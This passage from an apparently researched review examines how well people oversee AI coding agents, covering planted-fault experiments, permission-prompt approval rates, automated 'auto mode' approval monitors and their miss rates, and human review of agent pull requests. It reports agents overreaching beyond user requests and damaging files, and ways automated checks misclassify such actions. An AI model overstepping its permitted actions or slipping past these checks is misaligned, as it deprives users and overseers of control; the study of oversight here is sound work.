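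Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers refused. In real use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts and refuse the other 3%. If the testers refused harmless prompts at a similar rate, some of the 13.6% may have been unrelated to the danger.

The testers probably also did worse than developers at work would, because the code and data weren't theirs and a bad approval did them no harm. It is a little unclear who they were, since Anthropic's text calls them professional testers, but the caption on the company's chart, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, calls them developers. Anthropic also published the result to support its decision to make automated approval the default, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. Willison, an independent developer, still finds the general conclusion convincing,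 although he wants outside confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about protection from hidden malicious instructions. Developers guarding their own files may well refuse more than the testers' 13.6% of dangerous commands, but they would have to do far better to stop most of them.

People did far better in a smaller experiment with very different prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited people who don't work in software to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as announcing publicly that the user was travelling. The 34 participants who had to approve or block each action blocked about 60% of the overreaching actions and about 6% of those the task required.

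These participants saw an overreaching request every two or three prompts, in plain language and about things they understood, whereas a developer may approve a hundred routine commands before seeing a harmful one. Some of Yan's overreaching actions were also fairly innocent. For example, 30 of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. The group blocked about 68% of the other overreaching actions.

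Yan also tested a version in which participants first set their own rules for categories such as spending money. Most chose to have the assistant ask each time. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who had to approve everything, but felt about equally in control. Yan recruited some of the group later, so assignment to it wasn't fully random. The result is still a reason not to treat feeling in control as evidence that someone is stopping bad actions.

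| Experiment | What people judged | How often it was faulty | Faults stopped or identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Functions from a coding agent | 2 of 6 silently, 2 of 6 visibly | 39% of silent defects |
| Kaufman and Murali | AI-written assertions | 5 of 10 | 49% |
| Anthropic | Permission prompts in a coding session | 1 per session | 13.6% |
| Yan | Plain-language requests, each needing approval | 7 of 18 | About 60% |

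Of the four experiments, Anthropic's had the rarest faults and the lowest detection rate. The experiments differ in too many other ways to show that rarity was the cause. But faults are also rare in ordinary work with a good agent, so the higher rates in the other three may overstate how often developers catch faults in such work.

Quick acceptance is another possible warning sign. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 55 students in a first-year programming course a tool that suggested single lines of code. They did not warn the students that it would occasionally suggest a line that didn't fit, such as one that lowered a counter the student needed to raise. Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions with the tab key also accepted more of the bad ones (correlation 0.73).

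That correlation is partly a result of how it was measured, since a student who accepts every suggestion also accepts every bad line. Time spent looking at the suggestions correlated much more weakly with accepting bad lines, at −0.26. Accepting bad lines also had little relation to whether the finished program passed its tests, perhaps because students could repair a line later. The result may not apply to coding agents, because an agent that changes several files at once gives a developer fewer chances to notice each bad line as it arrives.

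### Understanding code that an agent wrote

In the billing task, a useful check depended on knowing what the code was supposed to do with a refund. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who build a program with an agent understand it well enough afterward to make such checks, although the study planted no faults.

Fifty-four computer science students had up to 50 minutes to build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe in which each player places two symbols per turn on a five-by-five board. The researchers randomly assigned some students an agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that offered only short, generic pieces of code, so they had to write the program themselves or adapt those pieces.

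Each student then answered 12 questions about her own code, seeing only the snippets included in the questions. Some questions were about which functions or other elements the code contained. Others were about what a piece of code was for, or how the page would behave if that code changed. Finally, the students had 20 minutes to add features such as a reset button, with help only from the chatbot.

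Students with the agent finished the original task more quickly and accurately, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. They weren't much better at adding features, even though they started from better programs. When the researchers adjusted for the quality of the starting program, the students who had used the agent did worse at adding features.

The seven students who sometimes accepted the agent's changes one file at a time averaged about 78% on the questions, while the six who sometimes let edits through automatically by sending another prompt averaged about 62%. The way they reviewed edits may explain the difference, but so may skill, because the file-by-file students had also done better on a programming quiz beforehand. Their average was still lower than the chatbot group's.

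Students with the agent knew that they understood less, and across the experiment students' ratings of their own understanding tracked their scores. They judged themselves more accurately than the confidence ratings in the fault experiments would suggest. One plausible reason is that students can tell when they can't explain their code, but not when they have missed a fault. Students still generally preferred the agent, and one said, "I didn't have to think at all."

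The experiment doesn't show how many faults these students would have missed. A reviewer normally has the code in front of her, so forgetting the name of a function matters less than misunderstanding what it does. The students also worked on one small exercise, didn't know that questions would follow, and used an agent based on GPT-4.1, now an old model. Professional developers reviewing their own projects may remember more.

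Still, the results are consistent with the finding that skilled Python programmers were better at finding silent defects. With the agent, students with weaker programming backgrounds produced websites about as accurate as those of stronger students, but understood their own websites less well. A colleague who sees only the finished code could easily overestimate its author's ability to check it.

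### Professional reviewers and naturally occurring faults

Two experiments planted faults in code that professionals reviewed, but neither reported a catch rate. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 software organisations as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. They rotated the labels so that some participants saw a passage with the label and others saw it without.

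Participants spent more time looking at labelled code, up to 60% more for complex passages. They didn't seem to read it more thoroughly, judging by how far their eyes jumped across the page. The researchers told participants that their performance wouldn't be assessed, and didn't score which faults they found. The extra time may have helped participants find faults, or may only have made the reviews slower.

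Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, had 447 Microsoft engineers review four pieces of code each, three of which contained two to four planted bugs. A statement that the code's author had used AI made no detectable difference to the engineers' ratings of the code or to how many comments they left. Almost all the engineers used AI to write code themselves, so the statement may have seemed unremarkable. Some may also have overlooked it, because it appeared in a short message describing the change, whereas Khojah and colleagues had highlighted their labels.

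Some of the Microsoft engineers left no comments even on code with planted bugs, and partway through the study the researchers began to require at least one comment. An engineer in an experiment might notice a bug and not bother to write it down, so a missing comment doesn't prove that the engineer missed the bug. But these were experienced reviewers, most of whom reviewed code at least a few times a week, so their blank reviews are a reason to doubt that low effort is a problem only with students.

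Planted faults may also differ from the mistakes an AI makes by itself. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 coding sessions with security problems in the AI's code that nobody had planted. Only two participants caught problems that hadn't been pointed out to them. One saw that the code for updating a profile trusted the user ID in the incoming request, so a user could edit someone else's profile by changing that ID. The other asked the AI whether there were any more security concerns, and it identified a risk of attacks that flood a website with traffic.

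The other 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities. The two successes in 14 sessions don't give a catch rate, because there was no complete list of the vulnerabilities and even the two who found something may have missed others.

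## Usage records from coding tools

Usage records from coding tools cover far more developers than the planted-fault experiments did, and those developers were working on their own projects. The records can show how often developers approve or refuse an agent's actions or interrupt it, but not how often those decisions were correct.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

The most detailed figures on how auto-approval varies with experience come from Anthropic's study of Claude Code use, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). At the time, Claude Code asked for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of their sessions, while those with 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

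Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. Anthropic found that people with about 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced people did so in about 9%. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise. In the library example, Ruth would at first approve each command. After some months she would let the agent run without approving each command, but she would watch it and stop it if it tried to access the reservations table.

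However, interruptions could rise even if Ruth paid less attention. When she approves each action, she can stop a bad one by refusing the prompt, which doesn't count as an interruption. With auto-approval on, she can only stop the agent mid-turn by interrupting it. Suppose as a new user she refuses a prompt in eight turns out of 100 and interrupts another five, so she steps in during 13 turns. Later she refuses a prompt in two and interrupts nine, for a total of 11. Her interruption rate has nearly doubled, but she steps in less often. Anthropic's comparison by experience covers interruptions but not refusals, so it can't rule this out.

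As Anthropic acknowledges, experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more human input. Many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction in 32% of them. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

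The figures also have a selection problem. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. People who used the tool that much may have liked auto-approval from the start. The curve would then rise with experience even if nobody changed their habits.

Anthropic's interpretation would be weaker if experienced users interrupted mostly in sessions where they still approved each action, or if they tended to interrupt only after the agent had done damage. Usage records could show either pattern, but the February figures don't separate out these cases. Among Anthropic's own staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because the agent needed less correction,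 which is a good reason but not evidence that they watched more closely.

Independent records give the theory little extra support. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers on public projects who had agreed to logging. Developers interrupted 4.5% of turns in the Claude Code sessions. That rate stayed roughly stable from January to September 2026, even as the share of sessions in which an agent wrote more than 99% of the accepted code rose from under 20% to over 50%. Because this is a trend over time, not a comparison of new and experienced users, it doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures.

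Developers objected far more often once the agent had finished. About 46% of their prompts corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something was broken. This figure is rough because a language model classified the prompts, and it agreed with human labels on only 79 of 100 test cases. The sample also leaves out work that developers abandoned completely, and 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool.

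Developers can object often without checking effectively. They objected about as often when the agent wrote nearly everything as when they wrote the code themselves, but a security scanner found 0.47 new problems per thousand lines in the agent-written changes, compared with 0.12 in the human-written ones. Two kinds of warning made up nearly half of the problems found, and the projects may have differed, so the fourfold gap is only a rough measure of the faults developers missed.

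Developers usually leave GitHub's coding agent to work alone for longer stretches. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) examined 7,581 of its pull requests and found no human intervention in 58%. When people did intervene, the median was two rounds of feedback and further work. Reading a change and having nothing to add also counts as no intervention.

### Runs of a minute and runs of an hour

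Most turns are too short for anyone to lose track of the agent. The median turn in Anthropic's data stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The longest turns grew, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

That growth was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that people were also becoming more trusting or more ambitious, and that the product was improving. From mid-January, the longest runs became somewhat shorter as the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. Run length is a poor guide to how much any one developer delegates because it depends so much on who is using the tool.

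Other records show the same mixture of short and very long runs. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses Claude Code telemetry from companies that buy Jellyfish's analytics. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) analysed logs from 43 developers, including themselves, who used Claude Code and Codex in their daily research.

| Records | Median run | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 45 seconds | 1 in 1,000 over 45 minutes (January 2026) |
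| Baumann and colleagues | About 20 seconds | 1 in 1,000 over 55 minutes |
| Jellyfish Research | 1 minute | 1 in 1,000 over 94 minutes |
| Zhu and colleagues | 38 seconds | 1 in 100 over 44 minutes |

Some of the differences come from measurement. Jellyfish counts in whole minutes, with a minimum of one, and includes time when the agent is only waiting. One of its agents ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process to finish.

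Jellyfish also estimated how much of each run involved a person. Human involvement was 30% or less in 83% of the longest runs, but in only 9% of the ordinary short ones. Part of this difference is arithmetic, since three minutes of typing is 60% of a five-minute run and 3% of a 94-minute one. The amount of code is more worrying, because long runs with little human involvement added about 11,800 lines on average, compared with about 1,000 for long runs with a lot of involvement. A few runs that generated huge files could have inflated that average, but even a much smaller number of lines would be a lot to read after one request.

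### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to a post that Anthropic published in August 2026. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people approve requests by reflex. That may well be true, but the percentage alone is weak evidence for it, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were sound.

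This is a base-rate problem. The earlier formula for the approval rate, 1 − hc, assumed that developers approve every harmless request, but they refuse some for ordinary reasons, such as preferring another approach. If f is the share of harmless requests they refuse, then

approval rate = 1 − hc − (1 − h)f

As before, h is the share of requests that are harmful, and c is the share of those that the developer catches. One known number can't determine three unknown ones. The table shows three invented cases, each with 10,000 prompts and 300 refusals.

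| Case | Harmful prompts | Harmful ones refused | Harmless ones refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky agent, perfect reviewer | 300 | 300 | 0 | 97% |
| Safer agent, reviewer who catches every danger | 10 | 10 | 290 | 97% |
| Safer agent, reviewer who misses every danger | 10 | 0 | 300 | 97% |

A researcher can't tell these apart without knowing which prompts were harmful, so Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands is better evidence of careless approval than the 97% figure.

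Bad requests may be rare, based on data from OpenAI. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,000 actions by Codex inside the company. Codex took 9,280 of them in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can work without asking. The other 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval, but an automated reviewer checked them instead and refused seven. If the reviewer was right every time, a perfect human reviewer would have approved 713 of the 720, or 99%.

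It missed about 10% of artificial test cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions. OpenAI also calls the 10,000 actions an illustration. The 99% isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 97% because products ask for approval at different points, as *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes. Some ask about individual file edits, while others ask only when the agent tries to leave its sandbox. Still, the Codex figures show that approving nearly everything can be correct.

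Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, against 3% of permission requests, so they don't approve everything the agent shows them. But base rates affect this comparison too. Rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for changes, and plans need changing much more often than commands need blocking. Users could therefore read both with equal care and still reject a much larger share of plans.

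Some independent evidence suggests that developers pay attention to plans. Baumann and colleagues looked at the agent's last action before each interruption. In 14.7% of interruptions, the agent had just finished a plan and was about to start work, though this step made up only 0.1% of its actions. The logs may record some rejected plans as interruptions, but either way the developers were reacting to what they had read.

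### People make the plan and agents settle the details

Developers' attention to plans fits the way they divide decisions with agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged whether the user or the agent had made them. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

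In the library example, Ruth decided that members could renew a loan twice. The agent chose how to implement that rule, and wrote a condition that allowed a third renewal. The plan was right, so Ruth could have read it closely without finding the fault. Checking plans carefully protects a developer from a misunderstood request, but much less from a silent defect in the code.

Each prompt led to about 10 agent actions on average. The agent took about eight actions per turn when users made most of the execution decisions, and about 16 when the agent made most of the planning decisions. Developers who left most of the planning to the agent therefore had more work to check.

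Users the classifier rated as experts in the task also let the agent do more. Their prompts led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for novices. Expert sessions succeeded more often. But the classifier rated expertise partly by what users asked the agent to verify and whether they corrected it, so people who visibly checked the work were more likely to count as experts. The study therefore can't show separately that experts check more, or establish that people who know what to look for can safely delegate more.

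The 20% also does not measure the share of execution decisions that people reviewed, because the classifier can't detect from a transcript that a developer read the agent's code and silently agreed with it.

### Standing permissions and new defaults

Many developers have chosen to see fewer permission prompts. According to Anthropic's August figures, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with the prompts switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either switched them off or chosen not to be asked again about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer.

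As of June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting certain shell commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says 5% allowed every command and another 43% had rules such as allowing any command that begins with "python". It doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with rules.

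A rule for "python" is broader than it sounds, because a Python program can delete files, change a database or send data over the internet. If Ruth adds the rule so that the agent can run her tests, the agent can also run a script that empties the reservations table. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had the same rule. One person's settings always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with no restrictions.

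Even developers who read approval prompts can miss the danger in a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. It found that users had turned on auto-approval in 80 cases, and that in 31 the prompt had shown a command without making its effect clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the prompt doesn't show the dangerous commands inside the script. The 80 cases don't show how much auto-approval raises the risk, because nobody knows how many sessions used it without damaging files.

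Logs collected by Zhu and colleagues give a rough upper limit on how often a person approved an action. For 253,391 Codex actions, they compared the total time each action took with the time the computer spent carrying it out. The difference, which includes any wait for approval, was 0.24 seconds or less for 90% of the actions, too short for anyone to read a command and click. At most about one action in ten can have waited for a person, and probably far fewer did, since software delays also count towards the difference. Codex doesn't need approval for most actions inside its sandbox, so the lack of approvals isn't necessarily neglect, but even a developer who studies every approval prompt sees only a small part of what the agent does.

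Developers now see fewer approval prompts by default. On 14 August 2026, Claude Code began starting new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans in "auto mode", unless the user or an administrator had chosen another default. In this mode, the agent can read files and edit the project without a check, while a separate AI model decides whether riskier actions, including most commands, may go ahead. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the tool resumes asking the user. In October, Anthropic said it would make auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps on the same plans.

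OpenAI had released a similar feature for Codex, called Auto-review, in April. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Cursor's documentation, lists an automatic review mode as Cursor's default by June. According to Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*, commands on an approved list run immediately, others run in a sandbox if they can, and an AI model assesses the rest.

These defaults make older and newer usage figures hard to compare. Experienced users had chosen full auto-approval in the 40% of their sessions that ran on it, but a session in auto mode today may only mean that the developer never opened the settings. Developers can also change the setting without meaning to. In a thread on Cursor's forum, *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, a user complained that the tool kept returning to automatic review. The cause was a box on each approval request, ticked by default,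 that changed the setting whenever the user approved a command.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic defends the new default partly by comparing real sessions. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic analyse their data. An AI model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A harm score of 7 represented damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

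Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap also appeared at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

Both percentages cover only sessions that the safety system flagged, so they don't measure the risk in an ordinary session. Differences in flagging alone could produce the gap. Suppose there are 10,000 manual sessions and 10,000 auto-mode sessions, and 20 of each contain serious harm. If the system flags all the harmful sessions, plus 297 harmless manual ones and 813 harmless auto-mode ones, the harmful share of flagged sessions is 6.3% for manual and 2.4% for auto mode. Auto mode would look more than twice as safe even though the risk was the same. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions of each kind the system flagged.

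Developers also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work. People with access to live databases may have kept manual approval because mistakes could do more damage, which would make manual approval look worse. If people instead used auto mode for longer and more ambitious tasks, the agent had more chances to do harm in that mode, which makes auto mode's lower figure more impressive.

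In "manual approval" mode, a person may not have seen the harmful action. Standing permissions still apply, so a developer with a broad "python" rule might never have received a prompt. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules, so some of its advantage may come from checking commands that nobody was checking before, rather than from judging better than a person who reads the prompt.

The grading may have favored auto mode as well. In earlier tests, Anthropic's automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. An AI grader could make the same mistake and record the harm as something the user had asked for, which would leave it out of the 2.4%.

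The comparison is still reasonable evidence that automated checking does no worse than manual approval as people actually use it, which includes granting standing permissions. It is much weaker evidence about developers who read each command and have no standing permissions. In the earlier post, Anthropic conceded that auto mode is arguably worse for someone who carefully approves every action, and advised against replacing careful human review with it on high-stakes systems.

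## Review records of agents' pull requests on public projects

Anyone can look up who reviewed an agent's pull request on a public project and what they wrote. Researchers have used these records to study how often a person reviews agents' changes, and whether people who review many of them become less careful. Both answers depend heavily on how the researchers count.

### What a public record contains

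GitHub, the site that hosts the projects in these studies, records who opened a pull request and when. If someone submits a formal review, GitHub stores the reviewer's name, the time, and whether the reviewer approved the pull request, requested changes, or only commented. It also keeps the inline comments, any later changes to the code, and the time of the merge.

GitHub doesn't record whether someone has read a change. If Owen studies Ruth's renewal feature for an hour and then merges it without submitting a review, the record looks the same as if he had merged it unread. He could also download the change and try a third renewal on his own computer without leaving a trace on GitHub. Such unrecorded work may be common. The 239 practitioners surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) said they gave higher priority to running code locally and inspecting its tests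 when an AI had written it. The reason for a rejection can also be missing from the record. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 717 closed agent pull requests in which 33% of the rejections had no visible reason.

Some agent work also carries no label, because the agent works under a developer's name. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) studied changes to the files that set up servers, networks and access rights. After excluding pull requests from declared agents and ordinary automation bots, they found traces of an agent in 12.3% of the remaining pull requests, which looked human, and the share was growing. The true figure is probably higher, because some tools leave no trace. When studies compare agent and human pull requests, the "human" group therefore often includes unlabelled agent work, which may make agent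 and human work look more alike than they are.

Several of the main studies use AIDev, a dataset of pull requests by five agents: Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, 2025) introduced the first version, which had more than 456,000 pull requests. *AIDev* (2026) describes a larger version with 932,791 pull requests, up to 1 August 2025. Studies of review mostly use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 projects with at least 100 GitHub stars, because it includes review comments and verdicts. Codex wrote about 65% of that subset and Claude Code only 459 pull requests, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). AIDev is therefore good evidence about how people reviewed agents' pull requests in the first half of 2025, but much weaker evidence about today's agents.

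### Pull requests that no person reviewed

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61.4% of the 33,596 pull requests it examined. AI agents were the only reviewers of another 22.7%, and a person visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 15.9%.

Duma and colleagues also looked at projects for which they had both agent and human pull requests. In those projects, people took part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the humans'. The low overall figure comes from the other projects, where, by subtraction, people took part in only about 10% of agents' pull requests. Those projects may review human work just as rarely, so the overall figure doesn't show that people had largely stopped reviewing agents' code.

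In projects with pull requests from both agents and humans, about 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with fewer than 2% on human pull requests. Duma and colleagues counted most other comments as human review, even if they only said "thanks" or "lgtm" (looks good to me), so a recorded human review doesn't always mean that someone examined the code.

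Later records suggest that human review became more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed a different set of public projects over time. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent pull requests that these projects merged had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for human pull requests.

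In a small sample from May and June 2026, Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) found that 44.3% of 230 merged agent pull requests had no human reviewer. The rate of human review ranged from 33.3% for Claude Code to 87.5% for Cursor.

| Records | Pull requests | No recorded human review |
|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues | Agents', all projects, to August 2025 | 84% |
| Duma and colleagues | Agents', projects with both kinds | 70% |
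| Duma and colleagues | Humans', the same projects | 69% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Agents', merged, mid-2025 | Over 50% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Agents', merged, early 2026 | About 14% |
| Amplifying | Agents', merged, May–June 2026 | 44% |

The studies cover different projects and agents, and Duma and colleagues included pull requests that nobody merged. Researchers also disagree about who counts as a reviewer, which probably adds to the spread. Suppose Ruth asks an agent for the renewal feature and the agent opens the pull request under its own account. If Ruth reads the diff and approves it, the record shows a human reviewer who isn't the author. If the agent instead works on her computer and she opens the pull request under her own name, she is the author, and the same reading doesn't count as a review.

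Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' pull requests get independent review either more or less often than human ones, depending on whether the developer who invoked the agent counts as an independent reviewer. That developer was the only person who examined 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, while the comparable figure for human ones was 21.5%. So a fall in the share of pull requests with no human review doesn't mean that a second person, like Owen, has started to read the code.

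When people do discuss an agent's code, their conversations tend to be longer than those about human-written code. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analysed 278,790 conversations attached to particular lines of code in 300 projects. In 6,519 of them, a person had started reviewing an agent's code. These took 11.8% more rounds than the average of 1.76 for human-written code, a difference of about a fifth of a comment per conversation.

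Some of the extra rounds probably went into getting the agent to respond properly rather than into closer scrutiny. In one 16-turn conversation, a reviewer asked an agent to move some changes into a separate pull request, and the agent offered to do so but then said it couldn't create one. People's comments on human-written code led directly to a related change in 47.6% of conversations, compared with 17.5% for agents' code. The 11.8% figure excludes code that nobody commented on, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that many agent pull requests get no human review.

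### How weighting removes the gap

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), which proposes audits of how well developers understand their code, also reports the largest recent set of review rates. It covers 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI, in early 2024 and from October 2025 to June 2026. It counts a merged pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author submitted a formal review within eight weeks.

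Pull requests without detectable AI use had a review rate of about 80% throughout. The rate for those with signs of AI use was typically lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. These figures leave out the accounts that merged the most pull requests, which Bodkin and colleagues analysed separately.

The 8.1-point gap comes from pooled figures, which count every pull request equally, so projects with many pull requests have the most influence. When Bodkin and colleagues averaged the repositories' review rates, giving more weight to repositories with more core contributors, the gap disappeared. In June 2026, for example, the pooled rates were 78.8% without detected AI use and 71.2% with it, while the weighted rates were 78.2% and 78.1%.

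Two invented projects show how this can happen. The large one has 20 core contributors and reviews 85% of its pull requests, whether or not AI helped write them. The small one has five core contributors and reviews 45% of its pull requests, also regardless of AI help.

| | Large project | Small project | Pooled review rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests without AI | 9,000 | 1,000 | 81% |
| Pull requests with AI | 700 | 300 | 73% |
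| Review rate for both kinds | 85% | 45% | |

Each project reviews AI-written code at the same rate as other code, but the pooled rates differ by eight points because a larger share of the AI-written code comes from the project that reviews less. Weighting the two projects' rates by their number of contributors gives (20 × 85% + 5 × 45%) / 25 = 77% for both kinds of pull request.

The pooled rates are better for measuring how much AI-written code enters these projects without review, whatever the reason. The weighted rates are better for judging whether reviewers relax when an AI has written the code, and they give little sign of it. Barrak and colleagues found a similar effect in merge rates. Projects merged 87.4% of the pull requests with hidden agent traces and 78.9% of the human ones, but within the same project, those with agent traces were four percentage points less likely to be merged.

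Review was much rarer for what Bodkin and colleagues call "fleet operators", 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in some quarter of the study. Their pooled review rate was about 50% in early 2024, below 30% from February 2026, and 20% in June. They may be people running many agents, but the researchers selected them by volume alone and didn't check whether they used AI. Some of the fall comes from new projects entering the sample. In projects that were active throughout the study, 44% of these accounts' pull requests got a review in June.

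A few high-volume accounts increased their share of merged pull requests from 4.7% in early 2024 to 15.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Judging by the monthly counts, they accounted for more than a third of that quarter's merged pull requests that no other person had reviewed. The overall review rate fell from about 76% to 69%, but it hardly changed for ordinary pull requests without detected AI use.

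Reviewers also left fewer comments per line of code. In early 2024, reviewed pull requests outside the high-volume group had 3.96 human inline comments per thousand changed lines. By June 2026, the rate had fallen by more than half, to 1.82 where the researchers detected no AI use and 1.44 where they did.

Most of that fall comes from longer pull requests. Dividing the same monthly totals by the number of reviewed pull requests gives a drop of about 24%, from 1.45 comments each in early 2024 to about 1.10 in June 2026, with or without AI. Over the same period, the average length grew from about 370 changed lines to about 600 without detected AI use and 770 with it. Reviewers may be reading each line less closely. But Bodkin and colleagues counted lines in automatically generated files, which people often have little reason to read, and more of those lines would lower the rate even if reviewers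 were just as attentive.

### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

Overall rates can change because different people are reviewing. To avoid this problem, *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracks each reviewer's work in chronological order. It covers the 400 people in AIDev who had each reviewed at least 10 agent pull requests, with a total of 11,429 reviews from January to July 2025.

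Each person's reviews were divided into ten equal steps, from earliest to latest. Approvals rose from 27.9% of reviews in the first step to 42.4% in the last. Requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and inline comments per review fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79.

The 14.5-point rise is the difference between the two ends of the range. Comparing the first half of each person's reviews with the second gives a smaller rise, from 30.1% to 36.8%. That rise is very unlikely to be due to chance, but only 52% of the reviewers became more approving, while 28% became less so and 20% didn't change.

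The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review grew from 3.9 hours in the first half to 13.5 hours in the second. This interval doesn't measure how long reviewers spent reading, so the agents' pull requests may just have waited longer in a queue.

Yu and colleagues also collected 6,618 human-written pull requests from the same projects, to see whether reviewers were becoming more lenient in general. In January, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of human ones. By June the human rate had fallen to 29.1%, about 10 points below the agents' rate. The gap was wider in July, but that month had only 207 reviews of human pull requests. General leniency is therefore unlikely to explain the rise in the agents' approval rate. However, this comparison pools all reviewers, and only 26 had enough data for a comparison within the same person.

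Yu and colleagues tested two other explanations, that agents' pull requests had become smaller and that the agents had improved. The typical size of the pull requests stayed flat, so smaller changes don't explain why reviewers approved more. When the researchers modeled approval using both a reviewer's experience and the calendar date, approval was related to experience but hardly to the date. If better agents were the cause, one might expect the date to matter more. But each reviewer's experience increases over time, and a median of 17 reviews per person provides little data to separate the effects of experience and date.

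Reviewers may also get better at choosing work for the agent. A developer starts GitHub Copilot's agent by assigning it a task, and Copilot was the only agent with a clear rise in approval when analyzed separately, at 9.1 points. The changes for Devin, Codex and Cursor were smaller, and their intervals included zero. If reviewers often assigned the tasks themselves, they could have learned which ones Copilot handles well and how to describe them. The code they reviewed would then improve as they gained experience, regardless of the date, and their approval rate would rise as a result.

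The approval rate has another weakness as a measure of leniency, because it counts reviews, not pull requests. A person can review the same pull request several times, and more than half of the reviews in the study were comments with no decision. If Owen comments twice on an agent's pull request and then approves it, his approval rate for it is one in three. If a later pull request needs only one correction, he comments once and approves it, and his rate is one in two. His rate rises because the agent needed fewer corrections, even though he approved one pull request each time.

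### Justified trust, workload or habituation

Three explanations for the rise in approval remain possible. Reviewers may have learned that the agents' code is usually good, which would justify less checking. They may have had too many changes to review and approved more of them to clear the queue. Or they may have grown used to the agents' changes and paid less attention without deciding to.

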